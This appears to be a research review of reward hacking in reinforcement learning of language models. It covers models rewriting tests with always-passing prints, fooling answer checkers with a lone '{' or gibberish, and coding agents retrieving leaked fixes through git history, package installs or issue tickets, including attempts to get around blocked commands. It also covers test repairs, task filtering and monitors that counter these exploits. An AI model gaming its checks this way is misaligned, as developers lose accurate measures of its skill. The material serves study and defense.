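Even an exploit that works everywhere is reinforced less strongly when the model also finds honest solutions. GRPO gives a hack a large advantage only if most of the other rollouts in its group fail. In a group of 16 rollouts with rewards of 1 or 0, a single hack among 15 failures has an advantage of 3.9. If eight of the other 15 rollouts are correct, the advantage drops to 0.9.

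Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that hacking can fade and then return when honest reward is scarce. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard Leetcode problems, and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. They chose models released before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training, so that earlier habits of this kind would not affect the results. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs:

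- **Failed hacking, up to about step 10.** The models often rewrote the tests, but the new tests still made real checks, which the models' own solutions failed.
- **Retreat, from about step 10 to step 25.** Since these attempts earned little, the models turned to solving the problems, but they seldom succeeded.
- **Return, from about step 25.** The models began rewriting the tests again, this time with print statements that could not fail, and hacking took over.

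Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing program looks like from their honest attempts in the middle phase, and that this improved their later hacks. They did not test this, but they did test whether a shortage of honest reward causes models to return to hacking. On easy and medium problems, Phi kept finding honest solutions and never returned to hacking, while Llama still solved fewer problems honestly and went back to hacking.

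A second test used the same easier problems but limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10 of the 256 per step. With lower limits, both models had shorter honest phases and started hacking successfully sooner, including Phi, which had stayed honest without a limit. This is better evidence than the change in difficulty, because the problems stayed the same. But with a lower limit, training reinforced honest attempts less and also gave the models less practice at solving problems, so the test does not separate these effects.

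The return to hacking lowered genuine task performance. With the tests protected, Phi solved 1.2% of held-out Leetcode problems after unsuppressed training on the harder set, compared with 15.2% after clean training. Penalising suspected shortcuts recovered much of the difference.

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the training problems. They built three sets of 992 problems, on which Qwen3-4B's initial pass rates averaged 20%, 38% and 49%, and tested every trained model on the same held-out problems. Without suppression, all runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average.

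To check whether the easiest set had only delayed hacking, Wong and colleagues extended those runs from 400 steps to 800, and found almost no change in hacking or performance. Among runs in which the model did hack, those trained on the easiest set performed about 4 percentage points better than those trained on the hardest. They interpret this as protection against the damage from hacking. Some of the gain could also have come from better training material, since a small model may learn more from problems it can sometimes solve.

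Partial credit made less difference. When Wong and colleagues made reward proportional to the number of tests passed, the first hacks received a smaller advantage because the other rollouts in their groups scored higher. Hacking took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant, and about as many runs ended in hacking. Final performance was only slightly better.

The order of the problems matters as well as their difficulty. In Deng and colleagues' runs, starting with easy problems and moving to hard ones led to earlier hacking than many other orders. They suggest this may be because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct rollouts are left to compete with a hack the model has already found. Adding easier problems throughout training may therefore be safer than putting them all first.

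Deng and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked. The starting model's hacking rate did not determine when onset occurred, since a model that hacked more often before training could reach it later than one that rarely hacked. Sampling more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack that training can reinforce.

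Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that predicts when hacking will begin from a few runs that needed less compute, and used it to choose four orders for the training problems. In real training, these orders delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The share of answers that were correct and didn't involve hacking was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, they measured this share just before hacking took over in each run, so the runs with the chosen orders had usually trained for longer. The gain is evidence that a delay leaves time for useful learning, but not that models learn more per step with these orders.

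### What the model learned before reinforcement learning

A model may also hack because earlier training taught it to. Before reinforcement learning, developers often use supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to imitate example solutions, often written by a stronger model. If some of those solutions involve cheating, the model can learn to cheat too.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this with an arithmetic game. The model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It edits two files, one containing the problem and a space for the answer, and the other containing the test. It can earn reward by finding a valid expression, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test to accept anything. Checking the expression against the original problem gives an exact measure of whether the model solved it.

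Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning. Only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the game. The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept the solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of those were hacks. After fine-tuning on this data, models that had been honest still hacked at a rate close to zero, but reinforcement learning then raised the rate sharply in some of them. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of problems, so it solved at most 4% honestly.

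The contaminated data also affected which exploit a model used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, a trick that appeared in o4-mini's solutions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any fine-tuning, always changed the target instead.

Some models hacked less after the same preparation. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether small models had seen too few hacks, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning data at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three models they tested started hacking sooner when the share of hacks was larger. Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at every share, so its low hacking rate in the earlier experiment had depended on the small share of hacks in the data.

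When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of problems, more than with any other countermeasure they tried. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning also let honest performance recover and keep improving. Instructions not to touch the tests reduced hacking quickly but did not restore performance. With a mild instruction, the share of problems solved settled near 40%. With a stricter one, the model stopped hacking, but the share solved fell to zero.

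Khalifa and colleagues describe the decline in honest solutions as unlearning, but they measured it while the models could still edit the test, so the models may have stopped using the skill without losing it.

Training data that contains no examples of hacking can still affect how often a model hacks. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary experiments in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* in which documents that only discussed a model's tendency to hack either increased or decreased its hacking.

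Some models are hard to train to hack, even deliberately. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research organisation EleutherAI, describes an attempt to do so with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. EleutherAI mainly trained the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. It tried several training methods and mixtures of exploits, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest programs with bugs that the weak tests had missed.

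EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked to, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, but GPT-OSS was much more inclined to use them.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI tracked how hacking developed in GPT-OSS 20B during supervised fine-tuning on exploits. At the first checkpoint, the model hacked in about 0.03% of attempts. Early hacks mostly looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of them followed reasoning that contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% later, when hacking was common. More complicated exploits tended to appear later. If reinforcement learning follows the same course, training can start rewarding hacks before the model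 intends to cheat.

Qwen 3 models tended not to hack in these experiments, but every unsuppressed run of Qwen3-4B on the hardest problems in Wong and colleagues' study ended in hacking. One difference is that Wong and colleagues offered a single exploit that worked on every problem and named the function to overwrite in the prompt. EleutherAI spread 26 exploits over its problems, so an exploit that worked on one problem would usually fail on another. Judging by Li and colleagues' results, this should slow the spread of hacking, but nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

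Training on varied environments does not by itself prevent hacking in stronger models. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a diverse set of coding environments that contained exploits. Both models reliably learned to hack and continued to do so in new environments with a different structure.

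## Stronger tests and answer checkers

The most direct way to suppress reward hacking is to repair the verifier so it no longer accepts wrong answers. Studies comparing training with the original and repaired verifiers report effects on genuine performance ranging from almost nothing to several percentage points. But many repairs also change something else, such as how many correct answers the verifier rejects or which tasks the model practises.

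### Three tests or a hundred

Zhang ran the most tightly controlled comparison, using MBPP. One set of models earned reward for passing the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and the other for passing about 105 extra tests. Both sets used the same 250 training exercises, random seeds, settings and amount of compute. Each run lasted 400 steps, with five seeds for each set of tests. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and Zhang repeated the procedure with two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

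Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the design and the criterion for success before seeing the results. If the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more, Zhang would conclude that the weak tests had done no serious harm to skill. After training, each model made 8 attempts at each of 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from a similar collection called HumanEval+. Zhang scored every attempt with the extra tests.

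The models trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74 points, and the one-sided upper bound, which Zhang had chosen as the criterion, was 0.75, half the margin. The bound was also within the margin for the other two models. In the training log, the models trained on the original tests appeared well ahead, with 8.37 points more reward, because the weaker tests accepted more of their programs.

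With either set of tests, training improved the main model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP exercises and by about 1.6 on HumanEval+, so the small gap does not mean that training failed. But these modest gains make the bound less reassuring. Training added about 2 points overall, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of what the model could have learned. Zhang also cautions that five seeds cannot reliably detect true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

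### Wrong programs the model already wrote

One reason for the small effect is that the original tests rewarded fewer wrong programs than the 8.37 points suggest. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests, but Zhang's audit confirmed only 48% of these as wrong, so wrong programs made up about 7% of those rewarded. The confirmed share was 45% for deepseek-coder and 63% for Llama, though Zhang audited Llama's programs less thoroughly. For the main model, the estimate started at 69% and fell as Zhang found more correct programs that the extra tests had wrongly failed.

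The false positives were also concentrated in a minority of exercises. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each exercise from the starting model and checked how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 exercises. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the flagged exercises were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A developer can therefore find most of the weak tests before training with little effort. Repairing the tests of 18 exercises would have removed about half the false positives.

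The model also could have learned to produce more false positives, but it did not. In 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests. Yet false positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference consistent with no change.

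To find out where the errors came from, Zhang collected new solutions from the three untrained models and kept the false positives, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Eleven exercises had a characteristic wrong output that recurred in training. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. On the exercise with the most confirmed errors of this kind, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one program that passed the original tests. Those tests rewarded mistakes the models already made, and training did not turn the mistakes into a strategy.

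Because 400 steps might have been too few for such a strategy to develop, Zhang ran deepseek-coder and Llama for 800 steps with three seeds each. The share of false positives again did not grow, while held-out accuracy kept rising. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the test would have missed a rise of about four points in that share over the whole run roughly 63% of the time.

An average could still hide damage on tasks with weak tests, so Zhang looked separately at 47 held-out exercises whose original tests were weak. On these, the extra tests raised the main model's score by 1.6 points and lowered deepseek-coder's by 1.4. Llama's difference was positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion. Zhang chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the disagreement between models is a good reason not to rely on it.

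The extra tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, so the experiment also compared two imperfect sets of tests. The two sets have no test in common for 313 of the 378 MBPP exercises, so about 1.25% of the programs rewarded by the extra tests failed the original ones. Zhang rescored the held-out work of deepseek-coder and Llama with both sets combined, and the gap between runs changed by at most about 0.1 points. Quirks in the extra tests don't explain the small gap either, because learning them should have widened it.

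The result doesn't show how larger models behave on longer tasks. A model of 1.5 billion parameters may write a wrong program that happens to pass, while a stronger model may learn why it passed and write such programs deliberately. In other experiments, the planted verifier errors that destroyed arithmetic skill were ones a model could trigger on any task, and MBPP's weak tests offered no trick that worked on every task.

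### Studies that found gains from better tests

Weak tests can do more harm in competition programming, because a program must be fast as well as correct. In one problem, the goal is to find how far a person can walk along a row of squares without stepping up. A slow program might start a new walk from every square. If the heights are random, nearly every walk ends at once, so the program finishes in time and passes. It fails only on a test such as 100,000 squares of steadily falling height, where each walk runs to the end of the row.

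In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) generated tests of this kind for 26,600 problems. They had a language model describe plausible flawed solutions and then write programs that produce inputs on which those solutions would fail. They ran correct human-written solutions to get the expected outputs, and kept an output only when those solutions largely agreed.

They then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same set of about 5,000 problems with the same training setup, once using tests from an existing collection called TACO and once using their own. The table gives the percentage of 105 test problems that each model solved.

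| Tests used in training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| TACO | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| New tests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

The advantage of the new tests was 2.5 points (fewer than three problems) with one attempt and 7.6 points (eight problems) with ten. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the same work, concludes from the TACO result that bad rewards are worse than no reinforcement learning, but this rests on a drop of 1.5 points, or fewer than two problems. The poster also gives only one result for each set of tests, from the best checkpoint in the first 100 steps.

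Another experiment in the paper suggests how much such scores can vary by chance. He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on one of its own solutions to each of 4,989 problems. The model solved 36.0% of the test problems in one attempt when all the solutions were correct, 34.0% when all were wrong, and 32.8% when they were picked regardless of correctness. Training on a mixture of right and wrong solutions should not give a worse result than training on wrong ones alone, so differences of a point or two on this test may mean little. The gain over ten attempts is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

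Even if the gain is real, it may not come from closing off false rewards, because the new tests also accepted more correct programs. He et al. checked both sets of tests on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. Of the programs that passed TACO's tests, 70% were correct, compared with 82% for the new tests. TACO's tests also rejected 21% of the correct programs, while the new ones rejected only 5%. One problem allows small rounding errors, but TACO's tests compared the printed text exactly and so rejected a correct answer with more decimal places. Little else differed between the runs, so the experiment isolates the effect of test quality, but it cannot separate the benefit of rejecting wrong programs from the benefit of accepting correct ones.

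*Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, describes another system for generating tests and reports improvements of 3 to 5% on coding benchmarks. A language model extracts the rules that valid inputs must follow, then writes a program to generate inputs. The system discards any inputs that break the rules. The best set of Themis tests caught 95.6% of deliberately faulty solutions, compared with 89.3% for TACO's tests.

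The 3 to 5% is the improvement over the starting models. To compare the tests themselves, the table also shows results from training with TACO's tests and with tests from Themis. Each score is the average of three benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | TACO's tests | Themis tests | Difference between tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1 | 52.7 | 53.9 | +1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9 | 55.3 | 57.1 | +1.8 |
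| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6 | 54.9 | 55.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 57.9 | 59.4 | +1.5 |

For Qwen2.5-7B with Themis tests, Ye and colleagues report an average of 56.7, but the three scores behind it average 53.9. With that correction, better tests added between 0.8 and 1.8 points. All four models scored higher with Themis, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one pair of runs, although the models are closely related. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tests, because Ye and colleagues also cleaned the data and dropped some problems for which their system could not produce tests.

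Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic collection with weak tests. The reward quickly approached its maximum, so the advantages almost vanished, and the model's average score fell slightly, from 57.2 to 56.7. Choosing harder problems with more tests raised the score to 57.7, and adding Themis tests to those problems raised it to 58.8. About half of the 2.1-point gain from 56.7 to 58.8 came from changing the problems and half from strengthening the tests.

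These results conflict with Zhang's less than the headline figures suggest. Better tests raised single-attempt scores by 0.2 points in Zhang's main experiment, 0.8 to 1.8 points in Ye and colleagues', and 2.5 points in He and colleagues'. The last two used larger models and harder problems, on which weak tests can be much less accurate. When He and colleagues checked programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for the hardest problems, only 18% of those that passed TACO's tests were correct, compared with 56% of those that passed the new tests. On Zhang's exercises, about 93% of the rewarded programs had no confirmed error. Better tests would plausibly help more where the original tests reward more incorrect programs, but none of these studies varied the share of rewarded programs that were incorrect while keeping the model and problems the same.

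### Dropping tasks with bad tests

Adding more tests of the same kind would not help when the tests do not match the task. *The Verification Horizon* gives examples from tasks that the Qwen Team built automatically from changes to real software projects. Some instructions refer to private discussions that the model cannot see. Some tests check functions unrelated to the request, or require the output to reproduce a typo in the original code. An honest solution can fail such tests, and a solution that passes may not do what the instruction asks.

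The Qwen Team built an agent that examines each task before training. It can read the project's files, run commands and inspect the tests, and then judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Against human labels, the version with the most reference material scored 90.8 out of 100 for clarity and 81.2 for matching tests, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Judging the tests is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what they check.

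An internal Qwen model did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of software problems, after reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks than after training on the unfiltered ones. It did about as well either way on a third collection, SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* interprets the gains as a benefit of more reliable rewards.

That is plausible, but the filter changed which tasks the model trained on, not their verifiers. It also removed many tasks that the model never solved, which had used up rollouts without teaching it anything. A model trained with the same number of rollouts on better tasks should learn more even if no wrong solution had earned reward. The result is good evidence for filtering tasks, but weak evidence of how much skill a model loses when its tests accept wrong answers.

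### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

Extra tests catch particular mistakes, while another kind of repair rules out a whole type of answer by changing details that should not matter. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a logical rule that distinguishes them.

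In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is the rule that a train goes east if it has a red car. But the ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. The model can therefore write only "train0 goes east", which assigns both trains correctly without finding a rule.

The repaired verifier renames the trains and their cars before checking the answer. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still gives the right directions because the colours have not changed. The list fails because no train is called train0 any more. Helff and colleagues call this isomorphic verification because the renamed puzzle has the same logical structure as the original. It also catches lists that look like rules, such as one stating that a train goes east if it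 has any of several named cars.

The renaming check could also pass an answer that only lists the eastbound trains by description. Such an answer would describe each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of all its cars and join the descriptions with "or". Those descriptions would stay true after renaming, so the answer would pass as long as no westbound train matched one of them.

To test the effect on training, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps each, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the repaired verifier. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. For the copy trained with the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary verifier's score then kept rising while the repaired verifier's score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. For the other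 copy, the two scores stayed almost equal.

The repair clearly removed the incentive to list answers. Finding out whether it also produced a better reasoner requires comparing the two models' scores after renaming. A gap near zero within a run is not enough, because a model that solved no puzzles would have one too. Helff and colleagues describe a plateau in the first run, but they show the results only as curves and give no final score after renaming for either model. The 3.5-point gap does imply that the first model's genuine score was at most 6.5 out of 10. The repair raised genuine performance if the second model kept improving after step 250, but stopped the hacking without adding skill if that model levelled off at the same point. With only one pair of runs, even a visible difference could be partly due to chance.

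Helff and colleagues also tested finished models and found that listing and real success can increase together. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 Mini solved 8% with low reasoning effort and never gained credit by listing. With high effort it solved 44%, and its answers to another 59 puzzles passed only before the renaming. Helff and colleagues suggest that models turn to lists when finding the rule becomes too difficult. If so, many of the listed answers replaced failures rather than correct rules.

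Listing also works on every puzzle, so removing it may help far more than fixing the same number of unrelated errors. The 38-point difference between two repairs in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests this. The training runs on train puzzles are consistent with this but do not measure it.

### Checking answers in mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, the usual verifier rarely accepts a wrong answer but rejects many right ones. It is a program of hand-written rules that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. Over 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they accepted only 86% of the right answers on average. They could reject 45° when the reference was π/4, or a formula written out in full when the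 reference used a shorter notation. The problem was worse for stronger models and harder questions. On a broader set of science questions, one widely used program accepted only 47% of the right answers.

Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by having a small language model recheck any answer the rules rejected. This makes the verifier more lenient, which rewards more correct work but may also create an exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rules alone, with the rules plus an existing model called general-verifier, and with the rules plus a model they had fine-tuned to compare answers. The table gives the best score from each run. The first two rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third is from GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark.

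| Training questions | Before training | Rules only | Rules and general-verifier | Rules and the fine-tuned checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR (mathematics) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Adding general-verifier raised the score by about 2 points in mathematics and 3.6 in science, where the rules had rejected correct answers most often. On DeepscaleR, adding a small general-purpose model with no special training instead raised the score slightly more, to 57.3. These gains came from rewarding correct answers that the rules had rejected, so they are not evidence about the effect of blocking exploits.

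The fine-tuned checker does provide such evidence, because the model being trained learned to hack it. Fine-tuning had made the checker more accurate on ordinary answers, but the checker also accepted some answers that were only a single symbol, such as "{", or long gibberish. On DeepscaleR, the model began exploiting this after about 450 steps. The checker's reward then jumped, while the reward according to GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used as an independent judge, fell steeply. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed.

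A developer who had used the rules alone would have avoided this exploit. On Skywork-OR1 and the science questions, training with the rules alone led to scores 3.2 and 5.5 points higher than training with the hacked checker, even though the rules rejected many correct answers. The science model trained with the hacked checker finished no better than it had started. On DeepscaleR, the hacked run scored 0.6 points higher, but only because the table uses the best checkpoint, from before the collapse. The harm from an exploit can therefore depend on when training stops as well as on how serious the flaw is. The comparison is limited because Huang and colleagues report one run for each checker and set of questions, and the checkers differed in their ordinary accuracy as well as in how easy they were to fool.

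A checker's ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to whether it was safe. Huang and colleagues attacked various checkers with 13 kinds of worthless answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and instructions to mark the answer correct. The small general-purpose checker from the DeepscaleR run accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of cases, yet no hacking appeared when they trained with it. They suggest the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, was not strong enough to find the weakness. If so, the same checker could fail with a more capable model.

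Most of these checkers write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, and a misleading answer can influence them as they do so. xVerify gives its verdict directly. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted empty symbols in only 0.2% of cases, and when Huang and colleagues used it in training on DeepscaleR, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The trained model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition, compared with at most 20.4% for models trained on the same questions with other checkers. That difference is too small to show that the model learned more, but training showed no sign of the late collapse.

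*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared training with rules against training with a language model as the checker, and found that a strong model-based checker mattered most when answers were difficult to verify. It attributes a weaker effect on DeepscaleR to that set's many competition questions with plain numbers as answers, which rules can compare well. Huang and colleagues still gained about 2 points on that set, so the benefit may depend on the particular rules and checker. They recommend keeping the rules wherever they recognise nearly all right answers. Where rules are not enough, they recommend using a model only for the answers the rules reject, preferably one that gives its verdict directly.

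## Keeping coding agents away from leaked solutions

Stronger tests cannot stop a model from copying a correct answer. This matters most in repository repair, where a coding agent receives a real software project and a bug description, and must edit the project so that hidden tests pass. Developers build these tasks from bugs that someone has already fixed. For example, the Qwen Team's pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* takes a merged change from GitHub, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the project to its state before the change. It keeps a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the fix applied.

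Every such task therefore has a known solution, often a public one. If an agent finds and copies it, the patch repairs the bug and the verifier correctly accepts it, but the model has practised searching instead of debugging. Searching also works on many different tasks, and exploits that worked across many problems did the most damage in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

### How the fix reaches the agent

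The nearest source of leaked solutions is the project's own history. Git stores each version of a project as a snapshot called a commit. As Gui explains, setting the project back to an old commit only moves a pointer, and the later snapshots stay on the disk. Even if someone deletes the branches that lead to them, they remain until git's clean-up removes them, by default after a grace period. Until then, an agent can print the fix with one command.

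The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes this flaw in the official environments for SWE-bench. When Xiaomi trained Qwen3-32B in environments that still contained the later commits, the model tended to look for them. Xiaomi measured this by counting commands such as "git log --all". Gui treats such commands as ordinary engineering practice, so the count may include some honest work.

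SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, had the same problem. Its original setup reset the project to the right commit but left the full commit history in place, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

If developers build a project with the fix applied, compiled files, logs and caches may also keep a copy of the fix. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a model that was supposed to write some missing code but copied it from a build folder instead.

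Network access gives agents many more ways to find leaked solutions. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a later pair of models, gives examples from five projects, including the testing tool pytest, the plotting library Matplotlib and the web framework Django. To fix an import bug in pytest, a model installed a newer release and read the corrected source. For a Matplotlib bug, it downloaded the current version of the whole project. For a Django bug, it looked up the ticket and read which changes had closed it.

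A model may also remember a fix from its training data, which no change to the environment can prevent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes that benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

### Cleaning the environment and watching the agent

Developers can remove leaked solutions before training starts. For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi deleted all commits after the task's starting point but kept the earlier history, which an engineer would normally have. It also removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and suspicious caches, but kept the outside packages needed to rebuild the project offline. Finally, it blocked network access and told the models not to retrieve existing solutions.

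Xiaomi then used a separate "hack agent" to search the cleaned environments for remaining leaks. It found many routes that the clean-up had missed and nobody had seen in training. Each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses, and Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

Cleaning only blocks the routes to a leaked solution that somebody has thought of. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that when the Qwen Team blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried other commands to get around the block. The second defence is therefore to monitor the agent's actions and penalise rollouts in which it looks for the fix.

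Before building its monitor, the Qwen Team reviewed how its model Qwen-Turbo behaved in environments the team had already cleaned. The model passed 60.0% of rollouts overall. It searched the project history in 21.1% of rollouts and passed 56.6% of those. In the 4.3% of rollouts where it retrieved a copy of the solution, it passed 72.3%. The Qwen Team concludes that cleaning had reduced the advantage of searching the history, but that actively looking for the solution still helped.

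These pass rates probably understate how much the shortcuts helped. Gui found that models rarely search for a fix on easy problems and search most on the hardest ones. If Qwen-Turbo did the same, it searched more often on problems it was less likely to solve, so a pass rate slightly below average could hide a real benefit from searching.

The Qwen Team's monitor examines the whole rollout, including commands, network requests, files opened and the final patch. It checks for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original change on GitHub or querying the identifier of a later commit. When a rollout matches a pattern, training penalises the tokens involved. At intervals during training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of recent rollouts, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and the Qwen Team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list.

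### A lower score with more clean passes

The Qwen Team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without this monitor and tested both models on three versions of SWE-bench. As before, passes that trigger the monitor count as hacked and the rest as clean. The table shows clean, hacked, and total passes as percentages of all rollouts.

| Benchmark | Training | Clean passes | Hacked passes | All passes | Flagged rollouts |
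|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No monitor | 36.49 | 41.35 | 77.84 | 51.49 |
| | Monitor | 64.98 | 0.70 | 65.68 | 2.13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No monitor | 50.73 | 23.76 | 74.49 | 31.19 |
| | Monitor | 66.33 | 0.84 | 67.17 | 1.59 |
| SWE-bench Pro | No monitor | 33.43 | 20.61 | 54.04 | 30.60 |
| | Monitor | 50.27 | 0.13 | 50.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | No monitor | 40.22 | 28.57 | 68.79 | 37.76 |
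| | Monitor | 60.53 | 0.56 | 61.09 | 1.31 |

On average, clean passes rose by about 20 points and hacked passes fell by 28. The ordinary benchmark score counts both, so it fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. *The Verification Horizon* reports the gain in clean passes but not this fall, which can be seen only by adding the two kinds of pass. A developer who saw only the ordinary score would have concluded that the monitor made the model nearly 8 points worse.

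### Whether the extra clean passes are extra skill

Because the clean score counts hacks as failures, it may understate the unsuppressed model's skill. Let s be the share of flagged rollouts that the unsuppressed model would have solved honestly if it had been unable to reach the fix. If its clean passes were all honest, its genuine performance was:

40.22 + 37.76 × s

If s is zero, the unsuppressed model's real score is 40.22% and the monitor added about 20 points of skill. If s is 0.54, the real score is about 60.5% and the monitor added no skill. If s is above 0.54, the unsuppressed model was more skilled.

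The unflagged rollouts give a rough idea of s. The unsuppressed model passed 64.6% of them (40.22 out of 62.24), and the monitored model passed 61.3% of its unflagged rollouts. If the unsuppressed model had been equally able on the tasks where it cheated, s would be 0.646 and the monitor would have slightly lowered genuine performance. But the unsuppressed model probably cheated more on hard tasks, as the models in Gui's study did, which would make s smaller. The final scores are therefore compatible with a large gain in skill, no gain or a small loss.

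In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain audited 731 rollouts of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. With access to the repository's history and the web, the model passed 87.1% of tasks, but an auditing model judged that it had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes. Counting those passes as failures would lower the score to about 32%.

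Jain then reran the benchmark with the project history removed and internet access restricted, and Opus 4.8 still passed 73.0% of the tasks. If it again solved the tasks it had solved honestly before, it also solved about three quarters of those where it had copied the answer. The clean score would have understated its ability by about 41 points.

The restrictions might have made honest work harder, since engineers also use project history and online documentation. But the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under the same restrictions, which suggests this effect was small. Opus 4.8 also seems unlikely to have wasted much effort looking for a fix it could not reach. Gui found almost no sign of such searches when testing it in a sealed environment, although the instructions and settings differed from Jain's.

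Opus 4.8 is a strong model, so three quarters may be far too high for Qwen-Turbo. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, depended more on the open environment and fell from 74.7% to 54.0% when Jain closed it. Even so, these results give reason to doubt that the Qwen Team's 20-point rise in clean passes reflects a 20-point gain in skill.

The training curves are better evidence that the open shortcuts did harm. In the unsuppressed run, clean passes fell sharply late in training, even though the ordinary score could remain high. The monitored run avoided this fall and had more clean passes throughout.

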